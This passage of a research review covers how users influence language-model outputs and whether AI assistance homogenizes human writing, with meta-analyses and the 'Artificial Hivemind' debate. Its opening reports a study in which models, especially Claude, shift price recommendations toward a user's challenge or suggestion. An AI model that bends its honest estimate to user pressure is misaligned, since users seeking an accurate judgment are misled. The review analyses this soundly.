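Cohen and Hage-Youssef conclude that a challenge moves both models more than the same suggestion made in advance. The evidence is convincing for Claude but not for GPT. When the user suggested $70 in advance, 85% of GPT's recommendations were within two dollars of it. When the user instead challenged GPT's answer up to five times, about 69% of conversations ended that close, judging from the study's figures. Giving an answer first may therefore have made GPT more resistant to the higher price.

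The experiment also can't show what a bare "Are you sure?" would do, because every challenge included a price and a source. It covered one product and two inexpensive models. The researchers tried a third, Gemini 3 Flash, but dropped it because its answers were unstable and not very sensitive to the suggestions. The results might differ for larger models or other decisions.

### Influence is not control

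Users influence an output if something they do changes it. They control it only if it changes as they intend and otherwise stays the same. A person who bumps into a thermostat influences the room's temperature but doesn't control it.

In the pricing study, when an intern suggested $58, only about a dollar above GPT's usual average, GPT's average rose to about $63. Mentioning the intern moved the price further from the intern's figure, so a user who wanted $58 would have done better to leave the intern out.

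The same response can be good or bad steering, depending on what the user wanted. If a manager has decided on a price of $78 and wants help justifying it, Claude's quick agreement is what the manager asked for. The same agreement is misleading if the manager wants to know whether $78 is a good price. If Claude changes its recommendation to $78 in both cases, the manager has a lot of influence over the output, but Claude isn't distinguishing between the two requests.

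Responsiveness covers only half of this question, because it doesn't measure how far the output moves for reasons other than the user's intention. In the first section's example, the supporter of a new tax wanted a stance of 90 and got 69. Suppose the supporter also mentions that a colleague opposes the tax, and the draft drops to 60. The supporter has influenced the text again, but it is now further from what they wanted.

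Researchers could test for control more directly by adding an instruction, such as "My colleague suggested $78, but ignore that and give me your own estimate." If the average price returned to its usual level, users could at least prevent the unwanted influence by telling the model to ignore the remark, though they would need to know in advance which remarks are likely to affect the answer.

### Sliders instead of words

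Changing only what was asked is difficult partly because words such as "slightly" and "more concise" are vague. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that turns phrases in a prompt into controls. In a request for a funny blog post that compares two phones in three paragraphs, "funny" becomes a slider and "3 paragraphs" becomes a number the user can raise or lower. A request for a table becomes a switch. Users can also select other phrases to turn into controls.

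When a user moves a slider, the system changes the probabilities with which the model chooses each next word, separately for each preference, rather than just rewriting the prompt. It can also highlight the parts of the text that a slider affected, so the user can see what the "funny" slider changed before deciding whether to turn it down.

Zhang and colleagues compared this interface with ordinary prompting in a study of 12 people who created and revised content. With the controls, participants got closer to the target preferences and said the system felt more controllable and easier to understand. With so few people, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The tasks also supplied the targets, which people working on their own texts may not have. How closely participants matched the targets is better evidence of control than their impressions, because people can feel in control when they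 aren't.

A slider most clearly helps with miscalibration, because it lets people ask for a little more or less of a quality without searching for the right adverb. It prevents side effects only if moving one slider leaves other qualities unchanged, which is difficult when qualities such as formality and reading difficulty depend on the same words. The method also needs access to the model's word probabilities, so users can't add it to chatbots that don't provide them.

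## Do people who use the same model produce similar writing and ideas?

People who use the same model tend to produce slightly more similar writing and ideas than people who work alone. In the larger of two meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, the average effect was about a third of a standard deviation. It was strongest when people had to solve a specific problem. Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Hardly any studies have tested whether the effect is weaker for experts, so we don't know whether the expertise that helps people get better results also keeps their work distinct.

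### How researchers measure similarity

Most studies use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists, u and v, is cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. Researchers average the scores over all pairs of texts on the same topic and treat a rise in that average as homogenization.

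Similarity scores have no natural scale, which makes it hard to compare studies. Some researchers compare each text with the average of all the others rather than with each one. With many texts, this gives roughly the square root of the pairwise score, so the same set of stories could score 0.49 by the pairwise method and 0.70 by the averaging method. Embeddings also mix topic, tone and wording, so two stories about a lost dog may get a high score even if one is a comedy and the other a tragedy.

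Another approach is to count distinct ideas. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, had a model summarize essays as lists of key points, grouped similar points, and divided the number of groups by the number of points. The result depends heavily on how alike two points must be to count as one. With the strictest rule, 98.2% of the points in essays written without AI were distinct, and with the loosest, only 54.3%. The summarizing model may also describe different arguments in the same stock phrases, which would make the essays look more alike than they are.

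Counting repeated phrases avoids that problem but misses cases where two people make the same argument in different words. Human raters would notice that two stories share a plot, but they can't compare every pair in a large set, since 1,000 ideas make 499,500 pairs.

None of these measures shows whether people got what they wanted. If a model wrote about a random topic each time, regardless of what users asked for, the texts would be very diverse, but users would have no control over them.

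### The early experiments

In one of the first experiments, Padmakumar and He had 38 professional writers write 300 short essays on questions such as what students should learn at school. In each of 100 sessions, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. When working with a model, the writer could press a key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or reject them.

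The average similarity of the essays' key points, measured by overlapping words, was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT, about 8%, was statistically significant. The two models each contributed about a third of the text, so the amount of AI writing can't explain the difference. Padmakumar and He suspect that InstructGPT's tuning made its suggestions less varied. The parts people wrote themselves were no more alike than essays written alone, so the similarity came mainly from the text that InstructGPT added.

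The best-known experiment, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories for young readers. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. They rated stories by writers with access to five ideas 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by people working alone. Usefulness included whether a publisher might develop the story into a book.

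But the stories were also more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, their similarity to the average of the other stories in their group was 0.87 points higher with one AI idea, and 0.72 points higher with up to five, than in the group without AI. Doshi and Hauser note that scores in the group without AI spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases were about 11% and 9% of that range. This comparison is a bit shaky because a range depends only on the highest and lowest scores.

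They describe the result as a social dilemma. Each writer gains from using AI and so has no reason to give it up, but readers get a narrower selection of stories. They and their colleagues later reported the same pattern in other tasks, including caption contests and collaborative storytelling, in *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

A writer may not notice that their ideas have become more like other people's, because their own ideas can be as varied as ever. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) compared the ideas 36 people came up with using ChatGPT and using Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with short, cryptic prompts. Each person's own ideas were about equally varied with either tool, but different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT. If ten people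 each list a board game, a podcast and a cooking class as ways to promote a museum, each list is varied but the group has only three ideas. The study compared two tools, so it doesn't show how ChatGPT users would compare with people who had no help.

### When the default comes from another culture

If everyone's writing moves towards a model's default, the people whose writing differs most from that default could lose the most. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Participants wrote in English about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for leave. About half saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The most common suggestions included pizza and sushi for food and Christmas for festival.

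The average similarity between an Indian and an American essay was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it (d = 0.44). Essays also became more alike within each country, but by less (d = 0.26 in India and 0.33 in the United States).

Agarwal and colleagues compared the essays that Indian and American participants wrote with AI to those the other group wrote without it. AI moved the Indian essays towards unassisted American writing (d = 0.22) more than it moved the American essays towards unassisted Indian writing (d = 0.12). This is consistent with GPT-4o's defaults being closer to American writing habits than to Indian ones. But the Indian participants also took more of their text from the AI (53%, compared with 42% for the Americans), which could have produced part of the difference even if the model were culturally neutral.

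The results are also less certain than the very small p-values suggest. The main comparison used almost 7,000 pairs of essays and treated them as independent, although they came from only 118 people and each essay appeared in about 30 pairs. A few unusual writers could therefore have influenced many scores.

Participants had few ways to steer the model. They could accept, edit or ignore a suggestion, but if they were writing about Diwali, they had to type enough of the essay for its suggestions to reflect the topic. The Indian participants edited suggestions in slightly more of their essays than the Americans did (64% and 59%), so they may have been correcting some of the mismatch.

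### Why two meta-analyses disagree

Two research teams have combined the results of experiments like these and reached quite different averages. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) found a small loss of diversity, which a conference paper on the same data, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts at d = 0.334. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found a loss more than twice as large.

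| | De Rooij and Biskjaer | Holzner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 19 | 4 |
| Effect sizes | 61 | 6 |
| Average effect | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Chance that a random score from the AI group shows more similarity than one from the group without AI | 59% | 73% |

The last row converts the averages into probabilities, as in the first section. A probability of 50% would mean no effect. Neither figure means that people's work became nearly identical.

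The larger estimate is much less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 1.33, so the lower end is close to the other team's average. When Holzner and colleagues left out one result that was far from the rest, their average fell to 0.66. The six results also varied so much that, by a standard formula, the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere from a loss of about 2.5 standard deviations to a gain of about 0.8.

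The choice of studies probably explains part of the disagreement. Holzner and colleagues stopped searching in May 2025, while De Rooij and Biskjaer included studies published until early 2026. One of the four studies in the earlier analysis also seems to have compared stories by people with stories by models alone, instead of comparing people who used AI with people who didn't. A model alone may well produce less variety than a person who edits its suggestions.

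Two more of the six results came from Doshi and Hauser's experiment, where both AI groups presumably shared a comparison group. If that group wrote unusually varied stories, both results would be too large. De Rooij and Biskjaer used a three-level model, which accounts for similarities between results from the same study.

Two studies with the same data could report different effect sizes, because the standard deviation used to calculate an effect size depends on what the researchers count as one observation. Suppose AI raises average similarity by 0.06. If the scores for individual pairs of essays have a standard deviation of 0.12, the effect size (d) is 0.5. If the researchers first average each essay's similarity to all the others, the standard deviation might fall to 0.06, and d would be 1 even though the essays are no more alike.

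This may help explain why effect sizes differed so widely in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), which compared ideas generated by GPT-3 and GPT-4 with ideas from people. The models' ideas were less varied in all five datasets, but the effect size (d) ranged from 0.38 to 5.54. An average of such figures is a poor guide to how much variety a company or a classroom would lose.

De Rooij and Biskjaer's is the better estimate of the average effect because it draws on many more studies and handles related results more carefully. It also held up when they varied the analysis, and publication bias didn't seem to explain it.

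### Which tasks make people more alike

The effect depends on how constrained the task is. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes how De Rooij and Biskjaer sorted the experiments into four kinds of task: open-ended exercises (such as listing unusual uses for a paperclip), idea generation (such as finding ways to improve public transport), writing, and visual art. Similarity rose most in idea generation, and the other three didn't clearly differ from one another.

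People may rely more on the model when they need a workable solution. Almost any strange use for a paperclip will do, so people can easily add their own. An idea for public transport has to be affordable and help passengers, and a model can quickly suggest several that do both, such as a single ticket for buses and trains. Someone without a better idea has little reason to keep looking. If so, the groups most at risk of losing variety include companies and public bodies that ask many people to solve the same problem in the hope of getting different answers.

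However, these experiments used different models, participants and measures of similarity as well as different tasks. A firmer test would give the same people the same model and vary only the number of constraints.

### How much comes from the way people use the model

In several early experiments, participants could do little to steer the model. Doshi and Hauser's writers, for instance, could request an idea but couldn't tell GPT-4 what sort of story they wanted. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (Wan and Kalman, 2025) extended that experiment by using ten personas to generate 300 story plots, so that writers received more varied suggestions. The resulting stories were about as diverse as those written without AI. Wan and Kalman conclude that the loss of diversity may come from giving everyone the same setup rather than from AI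 itself.

More varied suggestions don't give users more control, though. In the toy formula from the first section, they give each user a different default but leave responsiveness unchanged. Suppose two people both intend to write an opinion piece with a stance of 60, responsiveness is 0.4, and their defaults are 30 and 80. Their texts end up 30 points apart, at 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 60 = 42 and 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 60 = 72.

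When people can talk to the model freely, they undo some of the convergence. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), 200 people wrote stories of 250 to 350 words, some with access to GPT-5 mini, a more recent model than those in the early experiments. The participants with access moved away from the model's first suggestions as they worked and recovered much, but not all, of the lost diversity. Participants in other experiments may have had little reason to do this, since someone paid a fixed amount for a story can finish sooner by accepting the first suggestion.

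This makes it hard to predict how similar people's work will be in everyday use. A novelist has strong reasons to sound different from other novelists, but an employee writing a routine report may be happy to sound like everyone else. People also use different models, but this adds less variety than one might expect because the models tend to give similar answers.

### Has published writing become more alike?

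If AI makes writing more uniform, the effect should be visible in publications where many authors use it. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) examined all 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on how people use computers. The papers have become harder to read, but their vocabulary has become more varied and their sentence rhythm hasn't become more uniform. Words often associated with AI writing spiked around 2024 and then became less common.

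Kosch and colleagues found a rise in phrases shared between papers, their most direct measure of convergence. But the rise began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and by 2026 the measure had returned to its historical level. It may have fallen because authors learned to remove phrases that sound like AI, or because newer models stopped using them. The study measured wording, so it doesn't show whether the ideas in the papers have become more alike.

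Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, also found a change that began before chatbots. They trained two models to guess an author's native language, out of eight, from the abstract of a paper on language technology. The better model was right 73% of the time for papers published up to 2015 and 63% of the time for papers from 2023 to 2025, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

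Most of this decline had happened by 2016–2022, when machine translation was improving quickly but ChatGPT was not yet in general use. The further decline after that wasn't statistically significant, but with only 400 papers in each period, the test could easily have missed a fall of a few percentage points. When Utami and Sasano had recent models rewrite the abstracts, the native language became harder to identify than it had become over the whole period. Heavier use of AI could therefore have a larger effect than the published papers show so far.

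Varied wording can also hide similar ideas. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues proposed in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* that language models make wording more varied while making the underlying ideas more alike. They tested this with personal statements from 372,793 applicants to US colleges, written before and after the release of ChatGPT, and concluded that varied wording has become a poorer sign of varied ideas. For example, one applicant might write about "the alchemy of failure" and another about "the architecture of setbacks", but both could be telling the same story about losing a match and learning to persevere. If so, the richer vocabulary at CHI doesn't prove that researchers' ideas are as varied as before.

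Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* reports on research proposals submitted to two large US funding agencies, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. Proposals written with AI stayed closer to ideas that had already received funding. The AI may have steered scientists towards familiar topics, or scientists with more conventional ideas may have been more willing to let it write for them.

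All of these studies have similar problems. Researchers usually don't know which authors used AI, and topics, authors and editing tools change over time. De Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis found a small but significant loss of diversity in studies of real-world work, though it included few such studies.

More similar writing can have benefits. *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) warns that AI may narrow how people write and reason, but also notes that a common standard can make coordination easier and reduce bias against people who write in a nonstandard dialect. A reviewer who can't tell that an author grew up speaking Korean may judge the research more fairly.

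### Does the similarity last after people stop using AI?

Using AI may also make the work people later do without it more alike, but the evidence is limited. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 students who did creative tasks over several days, some with ChatGPT and some without. The students who used ChatGPT did better on the tasks while they had it. When they worked without it on the seventh day and again about a month later, the improvement had disappeared, but their ideas were still more alike than the other group's.

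This would be the worst of both outcomes, but the study had only about 30 students in each group, so the result needs repeating. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs of a lasting effect in the few studies that tested people on later tasks, but they call that evidence preliminary.

We also don't know whether students remembered particular ideas from ChatGPT and reused them, or picked up a habit, such as always listing an app, a campaign and a community event. If they only remembered ideas, the effect should fade when they face an unfamiliar problem, but a habit could affect any problem. Researchers could test this by later giving people tasks of a completely different kind. In Padmakumar and He's study, writers showed no such habit within a single essay, since the parts they wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, but each essay took only about 15 minutes.

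### What a rise in similarity can't tell us

Homogenization could measure lost control, but only if people's unassisted work shows what they intended. In the toy formula, all users share the same default, so the spread of their outputs is responsiveness, r, times the spread of their intentions. Under that assumption, if AI cuts the spread from 20 points to 12, r would be 12/20, or 0.6.

But the spread could shrink for other reasons. People may change their minds after reading a suggestion. Someone planning a story about a haunted house might see an idea about a lighthouse, prefer it, and get exactly the story they now want. Unassisted work also varies partly by accident. Some people write a confusing story because they ran out of time. If AI helps them write a clear one, their stories may become more alike and also closer to what they intended.

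To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask people about their intentions both before and after they see any AI output. They could also vary when people contribute. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that earlier studies rarely varied this or checked whether a person's contribution survives when AI does further work on the text. An unusual plot might be more likely to survive if its author, rather than a model, revises the final draft.

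### Are experts less affected?

Very few studies have measured whether expertise protects people from homogenization, and none of the evidence here settles the question. Studies of expertise mostly measure the quality of each person's output, and most studies of homogenization don't separate users by expertise.

Doshi and Hauser came close to testing whether skilled writers' stories stay more distinct when they use AI. Before the experiment, they measured writers' creativity by asking for ten words that were as different from each other as possible. Access to AI ideas improved the stories of less creative writers but did little for those of the most creative ones, though both groups asked for ideas equally often. However, Doshi and Hauser didn't break down story similarity by writers' creativity, so we can't tell whether the more creative writers' stories stayed more distinct. The word test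 also measures a general talent rather than experience writing fiction.

*Expertise elevates AI usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and Brinkmann, 2025) compared how well professional artists and untrained people used AI image tools. The artists were slightly better both at copying a picture and at producing something different from it. This suggests that artists can steer such a tool further from a given picture, but the study didn't measure how similar the artists' pictures were to one another, so they could all have departed from the original in similar ways.

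Holzner and colleagues compared participants by background. The loss of diversity was 1.26 standard deviations for people from universities and 0.87 for people from business, and only the university result was statistically significant. However, the confidence intervals overlap almost completely, and coming from a university doesn't show how well someone knew the task. Two of the four studies in that analysis mention experience or expertise in their titles, but together they supplied only three effect sizes, too few to separate experts from novices. Researchers in this field also define expertise inconsistently. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* points out that they have measured it by task experience, job seniority and even age.

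With AI, experts' texts could be more or less varied than novices'. Experts can describe what they want more precisely and are more likely to notice clichéd suggestions, but they also share training and conventions, so their work may be more alike to begin with. Suppose novices' unassisted texts have a spread of 50 points and experts' have a spread of 30. If responsiveness (the share of the spread that remains with AI) is 0.4 for novices and 0.8 for experts, the spreads with AI are 20 and 24. The two groups' assisted texts would look about equally varied, although novices lost 60% of their variety and experts lost 20%.

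A proper test would therefore have experts and novices work both with and without AI, and compare how much variety each group lost. Agarwal and colleagues used this design to compare people from two countries, so it is practical. Researchers would only have to replace nationality with a test of subject knowledge, and let participants write their own requests to the AI.

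## Can prompting make a model's answers more varied?

Prompting can make a model's answers more varied, but the gain in distinct ideas may be small, and users have to know to ask for variety. In a 2026 test with 15 models, one measure of variety more than tripled when the models were told to write as a poet who avoids clichés. The number of distinct ideas rose only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. Asking for several answers at once also helps, though someone then has to read them and choose.

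### Why a model repeats itself

Two people who send the same request rarely get identical texts, because the model picks each word partly at random. But if one answer is much more likely than the others, most people will get some version of it. For example, *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023) collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT and found only 25 different jokes among 909 of them.

Training on human preferences is one reason models' answers lack variety. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people tend to prefer familiar text, and so favor the more familiar of two answers that are otherwise equally good. In its sample of 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a model without preference training assigned its wording a higher probability. Some of this preference may be reasonable, since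 familiar wording can be easier to understand.

For answers of equal quality, they derive the following relationship:

probability after training ∝ (probability before training)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is the strength of the raters' preference for familiar text, and β is how strongly training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. If α is above zero, γ is above 1 and the most common answers become more common. Suppose a model compares time to a river in 50% of its answers, to a thief in 30% and to a weaver in 20%, and people like all three equally. If γ is 3, training changes the shares to 78%, 17% and 5%.

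But the narrowing starts before preference training, during instruction tuning, when developers train a model on examples of instructions and good answers. When Zhang and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model continue poems, each stage cut its diversity score by about half, from 45.4% to 20.8% after instruction tuning and then to 10.8% after preference training. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) tested four models on 100 open-ended requests and found that answers were already very similar after instruction tuning and became only modestly more similar later.

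Fortier and colleagues think the favourites come from the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, and that instruction tuning mostly brings them out. They trained a small Llama model on about 1,000 examples, including one that compared time to a sandwich. When they asked it for a metaphor about time, it didn't use the sandwich, and 48% of its answers compared time to a river. The model used the sandwich metaphor only after they repeated the example five to seven times. If larger models behave the same way, adding a few unusual examples to the training data will have little effect.

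The chat format may also make answers less varied. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the hidden markers separating the user's messages from the model's replies make answers more alike, even at a high temperature, a setting that makes the model pick less likely words more often.

### Why switching models may not help

Different models often give the same answers to open-ended requests. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a tree", usually eight times per model. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked for a tree, and "hammer" equally often when asked for a tool. When they could pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

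The models' favourite answer was the one that appears most often in ordinary text, out of all the answers given, in only 14 of the 96 categories, so the models don't simply choose the most common word. Models from different companies may resemble one another because they learn from similar data or from text that other models wrote, but nobody has established how much each contributes.

Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) found that answers became less varied over three years of releases. In Parikh's data, recent GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models gave more conventional answers than their predecessors, but the fifth generation of Claude reversed that trend.

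### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known study of this similarity is *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and used 100 of them to test more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. They had each model answer each request 50 times, then compared the answers using embeddings, the lists of numbers described in the previous section.

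In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a social media page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." In the most prominent example, a request for a metaphor about time, the answers seemed to form two clusters, one about a river and the other about a weaver.

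Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling, a way of picking a model's next word that is meant to increase variety. With it, 61.2% of pairs of answers to the same request still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that changes made when a model is used weren't enough and that developers needed to train models differently.

### What the re-evaluation disputes

In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues challenged the original study's example, baseline and conclusion in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* To test the example, they had a model label what time was compared to in 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in only 3.3%, so the answers had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, not two main clusters.

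This makes the answers look more repetitive. But Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the rare metaphors matter because they show that models can already produce alternatives, which a better prompt might bring out. They also asked 15 mostly newer models for metaphors about 12 topics, and the metaphors for time were among the least varied. The river example alone therefore exaggerates how repetitive models are.

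Their more important objection is to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared their similarity scores with scores for answers to unrelated requests, whose median was only about 0.11. Almost any two sensible answers to the same question, including two written by people, would score higher than that because they at least share a subject, as two metaphors about time do. An answer about a religion and an answer about oxygen differ in both subject and vocabulary.

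Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas, and 20 to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The original study's figure was 61.2%, two to three times as high. So the answers do repeat each other, but much of the similarity came from answering the same question.

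The stricter baseline may be too strict. It also comes from models' answers, and if models share a writing style, that style would make their different ideas look more alike. The effect that remains under this baseline would then be an underestimate.

The failure of min-p sampling doesn't show that other changes made when a model is used would fail. It isn't clear that min-p increases variety at all, since a reanalysis of the human ratings its developers collected found no advantage over ordinary sampling. Jiang and colleagues also didn't show that any change in training would work better.

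Neither team knows how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so many people given these requests might do so too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but didn't use the submissions because they suspected most came from AI.

Jiang and colleagues don't seem to have published a separate reply, but the current text of their paper is softer than the passages Schaeffer and colleagues quote. It describes the unrelated requests as a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline, and calls changes at the time of use "an important part of the solution". It still argues for changes in training, on the grounds that users shouldn't have to find and set up the right method themselves. That argument is reasonable, and evidence that prompting works doesn't refute it.

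### How models compare with people

Researchers have also compared models with people on simpler tasks. In Parikh's study, models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests. The tasks were to think of unusual uses for objects such as a fork, produce chains of associated words, and list ten words as unrelated as possible. Their statistical comparison used only seven models, each from a different company, so that closely related models wouldn't inflate the similarity among models' answers.

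Individually, the models were about as original as the people, but the models' answers differed much less from one another than the people's did. On the unusual-uses test, the average distance between two models' answers was 0.459, compared with 0.738 between two people's (0 would mean identical). The gap was also large on the other two tests.

Part of the gap between people and models on the unusual-uses test may come from how they format their answers. When Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses, the distances were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, so the gap halved but remained large.

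Telling the models to be imaginative raised the distance between their answers from 0.459 to 0.503. A stronger prompt, which asked for bold answers and promised $200 for the highest score, raised it to 0.576, closing about 42% of the gap with people. Telling the models to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492, so some of the gain may come from giving any unusual instruction rather than from asking for creativity. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

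### Does rewording the request produce new ideas?

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about…" on their 12 topics and 15 models. One told the model to think of the metaphor most models would choose and then take a different approach. Another gave it the role of a poet known for startling imagery. All five made the answers' embeddings more varied on most measures. The poet prompt worked best. It raised one measure of the number of independent directions in which the answers varied from 13.8 to 44.8.

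The effect on ideas was smaller. A model labelled the main idea of each answer. Among the answers it could classify, the two most effective rewordings reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas, which gives less weight to rare ones, rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but the increase wasn't statistically significant. The model couldn't classify 39 to 45% of the answers to the reworded requests, compared with 20% of the answers to the original requests. The unclassified answers may have contained new ideas or just been obscure.

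The researchers didn't measure quality, so we don't know how many of the startling metaphors were good. They did show that a user or a company can increase measured variety without retraining the model.

### Asking for several answers

Zhang and colleagues recommend a technique they call verbalized sampling, in which the user asks the model for several answers and the probability of each. For example, someone planning a story about a bear could ask for five versions, each with a probability below 10%. A model asked for one story tends to write the most typical one, but asking for a range makes it include less typical stories.

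In tests on poems, stories and jokes with models such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for one answer at a time. For each task, 30 people also rated how different the two answers in a pair were. The table shows the average ratings, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | List of answers | List with probabilities |
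|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a simple list produced almost all of the gain. Adding probabilities seems to have helped more with poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling helped less on simple questions with many possible answers, where it did about as well as, or worse than, asking for all the answers at once. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers, adding probabilities to a request for a list lowered the coverage score from 92.8% to 87.2%.

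The basic version of verbalized sampling lowered the quality of the writing, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though the drop was smaller in larger models. More elaborate versions, which had the model reason first or produce several batches, improved quality in the larger models. Larger models also gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

A varied list wouldn't make different users' work less alike if everyone got the same list. But Zhang and colleagues collected 30 answers per request, in six lists of five. If they compared every pair of answers, 375 of the 435 pairs came from different lists, so most of the measured gain in variety must reflect differences between lists. They didn't test which answer people would choose. If users share the raters' taste for familiar text, many may still pick the most typical one.

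### More specific requests and a second assistant

A more specific request might also preserve differences between people. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini revise 1,375 student essays using three prompts. The first was simply to improve the essay, the second was to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments, and the third allowed the model to rewrite the essay freely. GPT-5 then scored the results.

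| | Average quality (out of 6) | Spread in depth of argument (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Original essays | 2.69 | 0.27 |
| "Improve" | 4.55 | 0.20 |
| Strengthen the argument | 4.23 | 0.37 |
| Rewrite freely | 4.74 | 0.19 |

The specific prompt made the essays vary more in how deeply they argued, though it improved their quality slightly less. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that homogenization depends on how people use AI, not on AI itself. But all three prompts made the essays more alike in how well their parts connected, reducing the variance by 68 to 78%.

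It's also doubtful that the wider spread came from the students. Essays that GPT-5-mini wrote by itself had almost the same average depth as those revised with the specific prompt (3.37 and 3.36 out of 5) and almost the same spread (0.35 and 0.37). The model may have replaced the students' variation with its own. Two essays with similar depth scores can also make different arguments. No students took part in the revision, so the study can't show what they would have asked for or whether they would have liked the result.

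In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) asked 247 participants to write two short essays, with five minutes for each. Some worked alone, and some had one assistant, either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. Others had both models in different roles, such as one that raised counterarguments and one that checked the logic.

The average similarity of the writers' ideas was 0.735 without AI, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was statistically significant, but the difference between one and two assistants was not quite significant (p = 0.065). GPT-5.2 rated the essays on a five-point scale, and scores were 0.33 points higher with one assistant and 0.23 higher with two, a difference that could be due to chance. More people felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants.

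The study can't show whether the second model or the separate roles made the difference. The messages may also have distracted writers, so that they took less from the two assistants and their ideas stayed closer to what they would have written alone. Giving one model both roles in turn would help separate these explanations.

### What a determined user can get

Someone who wants an unusual answer can rule out the obvious one ("a metaphor about time, but no rivers"), ask for a list, or ask for less likely answers. In the poem test, verbalized sampling kept about 67% of the diversity the model had before instruction tuning, while a plain request kept only 24%. The model can therefore give much more varied answers than a plain request produces.

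Ordinary users may never see that range. Researchers wrote the prompts in the tests of rewording and verbalized sampling, so the results don't show how often users would think of them. The requests in *Artificial Hivemind* are a better guide to what users get, because they came from real users and were short (15 to 200 characters). But they were taken only from conversations with a single message, which leaves out people who asked for something different after seeing the first answer.

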